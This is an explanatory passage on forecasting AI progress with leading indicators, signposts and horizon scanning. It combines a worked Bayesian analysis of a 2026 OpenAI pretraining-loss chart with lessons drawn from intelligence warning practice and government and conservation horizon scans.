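# Leading Indicators, Signposts and Horizon Scanning for AI Developments

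## What is a leading indicator, and when should it change a forecast?

A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the outcome people want to forecast. Building permits tend to fall before a recession, and traces of a virus often appear in sewage before hospitals fill. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) look for similar signs because nobody can yet observe what future AI systems will be able to do, what harm they could cause or how quickly they will arrive. Candidates include test scores, spending on computer chips and the share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Few of these have a track record, and people often draw opposite conclusions from the same chart.

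One such chart came out in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, which large language models learn to do from an enormous body of writing during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model assigns a probability to each fragment that actually comes next, and its *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. All 13 models were scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

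In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Until February 2026 loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, its yearly drop went from 2% to 14%. The factor of seven depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

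Suppose a forecaster, before seeing this chart, gave a 10% chance to a lasting period of much faster AI progress. What probability should they give after seeing it?

### The vocabulary, on one example

An *indicator* is something observable that bears on a question nobody can settle by direct observation. Pretraining loss, for example, is an indicator of how capable coming models will be. It is a leading indicator because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training and before release. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. National productivity statistics are a lagging indicator of the same progress, since they move only after companies have bought the models, reorganised their work and reported their output. Whether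 an indicator is leading or lagging always depends on the event in question. Job losses, for instance, come after new AI capabilities but before the resulting spending on unemployment insurance.

A *signpost* is an observation chosen in advance to show which of several futures is unfolding, or whether a plan's assumption still holds. For the loss chart, a signpost could be OpenAI reporting by the end of 2027 that loss on the same sample of code has fallen by a further 0.15. That fall would take just under a year at the 2026 pace and almost seven years at the 2022–2025 pace.

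A *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which an action agreed in advance begins. Without that agreement, it is only a signpost. Pachocki has proposed something like this. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

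*Weak signals* are early, ambiguous evidence of a change that may become important. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls a remark that OpenAI's Greg Brockman made around March 2026 about a model known as Spud. He described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Before the loss figures came out, this remark was a weak signal of the bend in the curve. It was ambiguous because executives often praise their own products.

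*Horizon scanning* is the systematic search for new developments that nobody has listed yet, such as Brockman's remark about Spud, which was on nobody's watch list. It involves reading widely without knowing what the find will look like, then deciding whether it deserves a place on the list. Once a signal is listed, a script can often do the watching, because that only requires checking a known quantity against a known value.

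Pretraining loss shows why tracking a known indicator cannot replace looking for new developments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss would have reported little change. Over the same years, OpenAI's models improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on that stage. To track the improvement, someone had to notice the new method and add a second indicator.

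### How far a signal should move a forecast

The size of the change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The signpost above, a further fall of 0.15 by the end of 2027, can help distinguish between two hypotheses, "fast progress" and "no fast progress". The probabilities here are invented for illustration. If fast progress is real, the fall appears with probability 0.8. It might not appear because OpenAI might stop publishing, or because the progress might come from reinforcement learning and leave the loss unchanged. If fast progress is not real, the fall still appears with probability 0.2, since one lucky improvement in method could produce it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

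Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A 10% forecast is odds of 1 to 9. Seeing the signal raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a forecast of 4/13, or about 31%. If the deadline passes without the signal, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, which gives odds of 1 to 36 and a forecast of about 3%.

Although the signal is four times as likely under fast progress, seeing it still leaves fast progress less likely than not, because the forecaster started with a low probability. The signal's absence is also evidence, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose the signal had a 0.4 probability of appearing by the middle of 2027 under fast progress and 0.1 otherwise. If it hasn't appeared by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, and the forecast falls only to about 7%. Without a written deadline for the signal, the forecaster wouldn't know when to lower the forecast the rest of the way.

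Suppose a developer makes headlines by releasing a model that beats every earlier one on a famous test. If the probability of this event is 0.9 under both fast and ordinary progress, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 10%. The release may matter enormously to customers and competitors, but it carries no information about this question because new models beat old ones in both scenarios. Intelligence analysts screen their evidence for how well it distinguishes between rival hypotheses, a property they call *diagnosticity*.

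### The number people forget

How much the bend in the loss curve should change a forecast depends mainly on how often such a bend would appear without lasting acceleration, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Most people who find the bend alarming are thinking about the numerator, which is how likely the bend would be if the acceleration were lasting.

gw argues that a steep drop could easily occur with no lasting change in the underlying pace. People who follow the industry widely understood that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. gw does not insist that this happened, only that it is the null hypothesis and that METR's analysis should have included it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the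 drop is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but grants that OpenAI itself admits its sample of held-out text is small.

As a rough illustration, suppose two people both start with a 10% forecast of lasting fast progress, and both give the bend a probability of 0.6 if that forecast is right. One thinks the bend would otherwise be a freak event, with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the forecast rises to 40%. The other accepts gw's account and thinks the bend would have a probability of 0.5 even without lasting fast progress, so the ratio is 1.2 and the forecast rises to 12%. They agree about the data and about what fast progress would look like, but their forecasts end up 28 points apart.

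Other evidence on that bottom number is mixed. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A backlog peculiar to OpenAI could not explain a change at Anthropic, so this counts somewhat against gw. But two indices that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break. METR researchers have hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could change test scores without changing loss. A ratio of about 2, but not 6, looks defensible on this evidence, and would raise the 10% forecast to 18%.

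Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, and many people credited AI coding assistants with speeding up the company's research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread updated since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) noticed that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in 2024, when coding assistants were too weak to explain it. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, would produce the same speedup. The speedup therefore gives little reason to prefer either explanation until someone finds an observation on which they differ.

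The ratio also depends on the question. The loss data are close to decisive for the forecast "OpenAI's next base model will predict text much better than its models of 2025", but only weak evidence for "AI progress has entered a lasting faster phase". Mowshowitz takes them as further reason for confidence that progress is accelerating, which is fair as to the direction of the update.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the signals are independent given the hypothesis, so two such signals with a ratio of 4 each would raise a 10% forecast to 64%. Pachocki's post, METR's fitted lines and Mowshowitz's commentary all rest on the same 13 data points, so they count as one signal.

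### Counting hits and false alarms

Where an indicator has a history, one can count instead of guessing. Every period falls into one of four cells, depending on whether there was a warning and whether the event followed. Here are the probabilities from the worked example, spread over 1,000 imaginary periods of which 100 contain the event:

| | Event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 80 (hits) | 180 (false alarms) |
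| **No warning** | 20 (misses) | 720 (correct silence) |

The *hit rate* is the share of events that followed a warning, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of periods without an event that still had a warning, here 180 of 900, or 20%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives 4, the likelihood ratio from before. Of the 260 warnings, 80 were right, or about 31%, which matches the updated forecast.

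As the table shows, even a good indicator can give mostly false alarms when the event is rare. If the event occurs in only 10 of 1,000 periods, the same indicator produces 8 hits and 198 false alarms, so a warning is right about 4% of the time. A more sensitive alarm would catch more events but also raise more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

For AI, the cells are nearly empty, though there is at least one clear miss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss therefore gave no warning of the jump. Other indicators can miss changes too. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures around the time reasoning models arrived and found it in three.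 The exception was an index built on a test that allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suspects that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. A few such cases can show how an indicator fails, but they are too few to estimate a hit rate, so the probabilities in an AI forecast remain mostly judgement.

### Lead time

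*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of. It starts when someone can act on the warning, which may be months after the underlying trend changes. METR's fit places the bend in February 2026, but nobody could have seen it then, because a change of slope shows only once later models fall on the new line. Outsiders did not get the figures until 22 November, about nine months after the bend.

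An indicator's lead time needs to be at least as long as the response takes. Suppose that checking a warning takes one month, deciding takes three, and setting up a programme takes twelve. A warning that comes six months ahead is then ten months too late, even if the indicator has a 95% hit rate. An indicator with a 60% hit rate that warns two years ahead is better for this purpose, because it leaves eight months to spare.

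Real responses can be slower than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked, considers what governments would need if AI displaced many workers. Expanded unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work, so waiting for displacement to show up in the data would leave people unprotected. The report also warns that annual assessments will be too infrequent if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

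Earlier signals tend to be vaguer. Investment in computing capacity precedes the models it will train, but Sarma and colleagues note that computing power is necessary, not sufficient, for capability. Mass layoffs would leave much less room for doubt, but also much less time to respond. One option is to respond to early, doubtful signals with cheap, reversible measures and reserve expensive ones for stronger evidence.

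### Signals that nobody can act on

Some signals come too late for anyone to respond, or reach people with no power to respond. Whether a signal is worth paying to collect depends partly on the decisions it could change, and many would fail that test, although a forecaster may still want them.

Sarma and colleagues come close to this view. They suggest concrete triggers for reassessing assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research, but advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once they are reached. Sarma and colleagues instead see tracking as a way to structure continuing assessment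 and provide a shared vocabulary.

Signposts also help in judging forecasters. Nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on the arrival of human-level AI, which has not happened and will happen at most once. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasters on intermediate questions that resolve within six to 24 months. The signpost about a further fall of 0.15 is such a question. If one forecaster gave it 80% and another gave it 20%, readers will know by January 2028 which was closer and can give that forecaster more weight on the next question.

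## How do intelligence analysts use warning indicators?

Intelligence services have tried for decades to warn of rare events from incomplete evidence, a problem similar to the AI forecaster's, with the added difficulty that their opponents hide what they are doing. Since about 1948, US agencies have kept lists of the steps that the Soviet Union, and later other states, would probably take before starting a war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how analysts used those lists. Cynthia Grabo wrote the original text in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She worked for the US Watch Committee, an interagency body that looked for signs of attack, from 1950 until it closed in 1975.

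### Watching an army get ready

Analysts begin a list of warning indicators with what an adversary has to do before it can attack. Any army must bring up supplies, move its units or at least alert them, and issue the order. Analysts draw finer detail from the adversary's doctrine and law. If a country's law lets it hold reservists for only three months in peacetime, reservists still in uniform in the fourth month may point to a secret wartime decree. A recent crisis is even more useful, because it shows what an army does when it prepares to fight. The Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 led American analysts to refine some of the indicators on their lists.

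An indicator list may break "mobilisation" into a dozen specific actions, because the single entry is too broad to be useful. Grabo calls an expected step an *indicator* and information that someone is taking it an *indication*. Early lists also sorted the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but analysts stopped doing this because the order proved unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, while all the preparations for the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took place within a few days.

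Grabo recommends tracking indications in a chronology that lists each report under the date the event happened, not the date the news arrived. This may show that seemingly unrelated events began in the same week, which suggests that someone made a decision shortly before. The record will always be thin, because even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors see only a fraction of those. A blank beside an item can mean that the step has not happened, or that nobody was in a position to see it. Grabo wants analysts to write down which, because a blank is not evidence that a step hasn't happened if nobody could have seen it.

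In her view, ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. A better test of each indicator is how rarely it has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. That frequency is an estimate of the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Threatening propaganda fails the test because some governments put it out for years. Full national mobilisation passes, as does giving field commanders authority over nuclear weapons.

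Grabo argues that national-level warning should assess an enemy's intentions as well as his capabilities, rejecting an old military rule that intelligence should report only capabilities. Her reason is that the build-up of forces is often the best evidence of intention, since a state is unlikely to call up half a million reservists as a bluff. She combines capability and intention in five questions: whether the leadership is committed to the objective, whether force could achieve it, whether the necessary force exists or is being assembled, whether the other options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. An attack is likely if all five answers are yes, and less likely if any answer is no. Grabo answers yes to all five for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia in 1968. For the Soviet Union and China in 1969, she finds a firm yes only on commitment, and the border clashes did not grow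 into a war.

The cases fit well, but Grabo chose them knowing how they had ended. Her evidence on the method's record is also inconsistent. The book's introduction recounts a claim that indications analysts correctly forecast North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, while a later chapter says the United States was not even alerted to the possibility. She observes that a minority of analysts has often been right when the majority was wrong, but she does not count the minorities who predicted wars that never came, so nobody can work out a false-alarm rate.

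### Several futures at once

Analysts who work from a list of preparations for war will tend to look for signs of war. The *signposts of change* technique, described in the CIA's 2009 handbook of analytic methods, *A Tradecraft Primer*, starts from several scenarios instead. Analysts write a separate list of the events they would expect under each scenario, then review the lists regularly and record which items have changed. In the handbook's example, they track political instability in a country and colour-code each indicator from low to serious concern.

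Agreeing on the list of indicators in advance helps people settle what would count as trouble before they have a position to defend. The method's weak point is its final step, which treats the scenario with the most changed indicators as the most likely, so a hostile speech counts as much as a mobilisation. *Indicators* (2012), training slides from Pherson Associates, applies a stricter standard, defining an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the event in question were also occurring.

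Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, built a method around the same concern. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), he observes that most analysts pick the answer they find likely, check that the evidence fits it, and stop. But the evidence usually fits other answers too. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which is a sign that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness.

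Heuer's procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, including ones that nothing yet supports, such as deception by the enemy. The analyst then lists the evidence, including the absence of things that should have appeared, and draws up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. For each row, the analyst judges how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then rewords the hypotheses where necessary and drops evidence that fits them all equally. For each column, the analyst tries to reject the hypothesis, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and names signposts, which are future events that would show the judgement to be wrong.

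Suppose a country sends troops to its neighbour's border. It may be planning an attack, applying pressure without planning to attack, or holding an exercise. Each cell below gives an invented probability of seeing the observation if that hypothesis is true. Heuer suggests estimating such probabilities as a refinement in some cases.

| Observation | Attack | Pressure | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
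| Large forces move to the border | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The government denies any plan to attack | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| State television turns on the neighbour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Field hospitals receive blood supplies | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The denial is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. The television campaign is evidence against an exercise, but it doesn't help distinguish an attack from pressure. Blood spoils and exercises rarely need it, so its arrival is six times as likely under the attack hypothesis as under the pressure hypothesis, and twelve times as likely as under the exercise hypothesis.

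Suppose the analyst starts with probabilities of 10% for an attack, 30% for pressure and 60% for an exercise, and treats the observations as independent given each hypothesis. The troops, the denial and the television campaign together raise the probability of an attack to only 20% and of pressure to 60%. The report about blood then raises the probability of an attack to 63%. That report is the one most worth checking, because if it is false, the probability of an attack falls back to 20%.

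Heuer's simpler version marks each cell as consistent or inconsistent and ranks the hypotheses roughly by how few inconsistencies they have. In this matrix an attack has none, pressure has one and an exercise has two, so an attack ranks first. If the starting forecast is instead 1% for an attack, 39% for pressure and 60% for an exercise, Bayes' rule gives an attack 12% and pressure 78% on the same evidence. The tally still ranks an attack first because it leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. An analyst could add that as another row of evidence, but has to remember to do so.

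### What experiments have found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked, on a task with known correct probabilities. Those assigned the method skipped some of its steps and were less likely to use relevant base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes.

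Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already scored the answers from the same experiment. The group using Heuer's method was slightly less accurate than the other group, and its probabilities were less coherent (for instance, they more often failed to add up to 100%). Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up, and then averaging across analysts, cut the mean error by 61%. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, again found no gain in coherence from the method, this time with 227 participants and evidence of varying reliability.

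There is a little evidence that structured methods help. A footnote in Grabo's book cites an experiment by Robert Folker, published in 2000, in which analysts familiar with such methods did better on two historical scenarios. RAND found that the agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques while making little effort to assess whether these improved analysis.

The laboratory results are a good reason not to trust the tally. They provide less evidence about Heuer's first step, generating hypotheses, because participants were given the hypotheses. In real warning failures, the people in charge had sometimes already dismissed the right hypothesis.

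### 1941, 1973 and 2022

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii. She calls a clue that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around it *noise*. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. In one, sent in September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the Pearl Harbor anchorage into five areas and report on the ships in each. Those areas now look like a grid for bombers, but hindsight makes most signals look clearer than they were. Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and elsewhere, and Washington took the request for routine spying. On 27 November the US Navy sent a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. On the morning of the attack,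 radar operators in Hawaii picked up the approaching aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had the relevant material before Pearl Harbor but lost it among too much irrelevant material. Ariel Levite disputed this in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), arguing that there were too few good signals in 1941. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when codebreakers learned both the target and the approximate date, and the navy set an ambush. Levite has a point, because most of the clues Wohlstetter lists were strong evidence of war with Japan but weak evidence of an attack on Hawaii in particular. The remedy would be better analysis if Wohlstetter is right, and better collection if Levite is.

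Israel's problem in 1973 was different, because its analysts could watch the Egyptian army across the Suez Canal. When Egyptian forces massed there in the spring, the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat seriously, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. In May Israel raised its readiness and partly mobilised, which is usually estimated to have cost more than $10 million. No attack came, and Zeira's standing rose. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said he had considered attacking that month and put it off, so the warning may not have been simply a false alarm.

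Egyptian forces massed again in the autumn, and Zeira's directorate took the build-up for an exercise. It relied on a theory, which Israelis came to call "the Concept", that Egypt would not fight until it could strike Israel's air bases and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. At the start of October a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the paper up. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. An exercise would not explain the evacuation, which made it far more diagnostic than the build-up, yet on 5 October the directorate still rated war improbable. Early the next morning, a well-placed Egyptian source reported that the attack would come that day. It began at about two in the afternoon, although Israel's defence plans counted on at least 48 hours' warning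 to call up its reserves.

Grabo thinks the Israelis were largely right about Egypt's capability: Egypt could not defeat them, but they were wrong to believe its forces could not even cross the canal. They missed that Sadat expected to gain politically from a war even if he lost it. American analysts did no better. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes an official post-mortem that called their work "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

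Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, by contrast, the warning was public. Russia had massed troops in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, so the second build-up that autumn could have looked like another attempt to apply pressure. In early December, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In late January they said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, which Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied.

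French intelligence also saw the build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. These were sensible answers to two of Grabo's five questions, but Vladimir Putin answered them differently. The method works only if analysts answer the questions as the adversary would.

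The Americans were right about Russia's intentions but badly wrong about capability, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and this one belongs in the middle. It gave governments weeks to send weapons and prepare sanctions, but it did not stop the war.

### Are some failures inevitable?

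Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders who receive a warning may not believe it or may decide not to act on it. Every remedy also has a drawback. An agency that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms, like Israel's in May 1973, until its audience stops listening. Colleagues soon discount an official devil's advocate, because disagreeing is the job. Betts expected reforms to bring marginal gains, and thought governments should make plans that could survive a surprise.

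Some later evidence supports him. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes military officers who held strong but differing views about what would count as a clear signal of impending war. Professionals who cannot agree on that in a calm discussion are unlikely to agree during a crisis.

Uri Bar-Joseph replies in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that a few people were largely responsible for the failure of October 1973. He argues that Zeira kept special listening devices switched off while letting his superiors believe they were working. Telling them the truth might have changed the decision. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) studies successes such as Midway alongside the failures, and finds that warnings work when they are specific and the leaders who get them are receptive. A government can at least spend money on making warnings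 more specific.

Both replies show that particular failures were avoidable, which is compatible with Betts's claim that some failures will always happen. His claim follows from the trade-off between misses and false alarms, because any threshold short of permanent alarm will miss something. Grabo, who believed in the method more than most, also expected to be surprised again. Neither side can say how often failures will happen, so the argument does not settle how much to spend on warning.

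### What carries over to AI

A large training run resembles an army in the ways that matter to Grabo. The developer needs a site, a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, and has to arrange most of this long before the run begins. These preparations are also too expensive to be a bluff. An analyst could easily list the indicators, but outsiders may not be able to observe all of them. The indicators' main weakness is low diagnosticity. A data centre that can train a new model can also run existing ones for customers, so an analyst cannot tell from the building alone which use its owner intends.

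A small team may develop an algorithmic advance on machines the company already owns, so an outsider watching construction sites would see nothing unusual. Two cases in Grabo show the difference visible preparations make. In 1962 the Soviet Union prepared to send missiles and thousands of troops to Cuba without a rumour reaching the West, and American analysts noticed something only because the force had to travel by sea. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border through Berlin overnight. Western intelligence collection was better there than anywhere else in the communist world, and analysts had studied the available indications carefully, but these pointed to a different and milder measure. Grabo struggles to identify any evidence the analysts ignored.

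If a developer needs more hardware to exploit a new training method, its orders for chips and power may reveal the method, as in the case of the Cuban expedition. A method that runs on existing hardware is closer to the Berlin case, because the developer doesn't need to place such orders.

Grabo considers access to the enemy's decision, or to the order itself, the only unequivocal indication of an attack. AI capabilities have no equivalent, since developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Even a spy inside the company developing a model might therefore be unable to give a clear warning. If an advance has no visible preparations, the first usable sign may be the model's test results, so the lead time may be no longer than the gap between testing and release. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) warn in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*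 that once a new technology is out, it may be too late to shape its uses.

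## How does horizon scanning find developments nobody has listed in advance?

Analysts can list the steps towards an invasion because they know what an army has to do before it attacks, but they can't list the steps towards a training method that nobody has thought of. Horizon scanning is meant for such cases. Much of its theory goes back to Igor Ansoff, a Russian-American mathematician who helped to found the study of corporate strategy. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, noted that most of the companies surprised by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Such systems need precise information, and by the time it is available it may be too late to respond.

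Ansoff divided knowledge of a coming change into five levels. At the first level, managers sense only that something is coming. They then learn where it will come from, what it is, how they could respond, and finally what the response would achieve. In his example, electronics firms in the 1940s could know that solid-state physics would produce something important before anyone had invented the transistor.

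A firm should respond more strongly as it learns more about a threat or opportunity. When it has only a vague signal, it can watch the area more closely. Once it knows the source, it can make itself more flexible, for instance by hiring people who understand the new field and avoiding long commitments to the old one. It should take direct action, such as building a factory, only when the threat or opportunity is concrete.

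Acting early on a weak signal leaves less to do when a clear warning arrives. The government in the earlier example needed 16 months to respond but had only six months' warning. Suppose a weak signal had already led it to check the facts, agree on a plan and complete seven of the twelve months of setting up its programme. It would have five months of work left when the warning came, and could finish in time.

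The scheme depends on somebody taking vague signals seriously. *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) says that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies.

### A scan from start to finish

The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) sets out five steps for civil servants who have never run a scan. A small project team first recruits scanners, no more than ten to begin with, from varied backgrounds. The team then picks sources outside the organisation's usual reading, such as trade journals, foreign newspapers, researchers' social media accounts and other people's scans.

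In the third step, each scanner writes one page a week about a development, explaining how it relates to the question and why it might matter. Ten scanners produce 60 pages in six weeks. Under the manual's instructions, scanners include ideas that seem irrelevant at first, so one who came across Greg Brockman's remark about the Spud model, for example, would write it up even though it might be a boast.

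In the fourth step, the group filters and clusters the pages, usually at a workshop. It could sort them under standard headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), but the manual suggests that themes that emerge from the pages are often more interesting. The remark about Spud is weak evidence on its own, but if other pages described researchers returning to pretraining and unusually large orders for chips, the three together would start to look like a theme.

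The group then scores each theme from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the team writes a report on perhaps four to eight of the themes. On GO-Science's companion form, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), users also enter when the impact would come.

Scoring is the step most likely to discard the developments the scan is meant to find. People tend to rate unfamiliar developments as unlikely, and weak signals are by definition unfamiliar to most people. The manual partly corrects for this by telling the team to report unlikely themes if their impact would be high. It has no step for checking years later which themes materialized, so a department could scan for a decade without learning whether it was good at scanning.

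Singapore has run its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme since 2004. In GovInsider's *Revealed*, Peter Ho, who founded the government's Centre for Strategic Futures, traces the interest in horizon scanning to a series of shocks: the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the discovery of a terrorist network in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. The programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, described three centres in an interview with Brockmann (2013), in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*: one wrote about emerging risks, another trained officials in classes of 20 to 30, and a third built software for sifting large amounts of text.

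Chew's main difficulty was getting busy officials to take part. Projects that already had a senior backer were much easier to run, but this favoured ideas that senior people already found plausible, and many of the best ideas are counter-intuitive. Chew's evidence that the programme worked was that some sceptics changed their minds after a workshop, which shows that officials liked the tools. Singapore's foresight office says it wants to prepare for the future rather than predict it, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Foresight and crisis preparedness*. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate.

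### Fifteen issues, ten years later

The best evidence on whether scans work comes from nature conservation. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, took up scanning after a US plan to promote biofuels caught his attention (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019, *Conservation issues on the horizon*). Since 2009 he has led an annual scan listing 15 little-known issues that could greatly affect wildlife.

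The panel narrows a long list of topics to a few. For *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues*, 25 scientists and practitioners submitted 97 topics. They scored these for novelty and likely impact using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds. They then discussed the top 38 and scored them again to choose the final 15.

After ten years the organisers went back to the first list. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed each of the 15 issues through scientific papers and news reports. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

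A third of the list therefore became major issues, or almost three-quarters if moderate effects count. This looks good for topics that were obscure when the panel chose them, but there is nothing to compare it with, because *Ten Years On* reports no figures for the topics the panel rejected. If a third of those also became major, the scoring added nothing. Sutherland and colleagues also graded their own scan. The review doesn't give a hit rate either, which would require listing the important conservation issues of the 2010s and counting how many the panel had named in 2009. Both checks would take little work for anyone who keeps the long list.

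The review also found little relation between the panellists' expertise and the topics they identified. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect specialists to nominate their own fields.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable check of an expert scan about AI. The closest evidence comes from software that forecasts which areas of research will grow, because there are many of these forecasts and they have dates.

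### How software searches the literature

Analysts can follow a research area by searching for its keywords, but someone has to choose those keywords. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such searches can become outdated. Other methods look for patterns in the literature as a whole.

One pattern is *co-citation*, which the information scientist Henry Small proposed as a measure in 1973. Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both. If many later papers cite the same pair, the two probably belong to one line of work, and software can join such pairs into clusters. A cluster of heavily co-cited papers, together with the recent papers that cite them, is a *research front*. A new front can show up before researchers have agreed on a name for it, but only after other people have published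 papers that cite the early work.

*Burst detection* looks for words whose use suddenly rises. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, published the standard method in 2002. It assumes that a word is either in a normal state or in a burst, and charges a penalty for switching into a burst so that random blips do not count. Suppose a word normally appears in 1% of papers and in a burst would appear in 2%. This year it appears in *k* of 1,000 papers. The evidence for a burst is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

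*k* ln(0.02/0.01) + (1,000 − *k*) ln(0.98/0.99)

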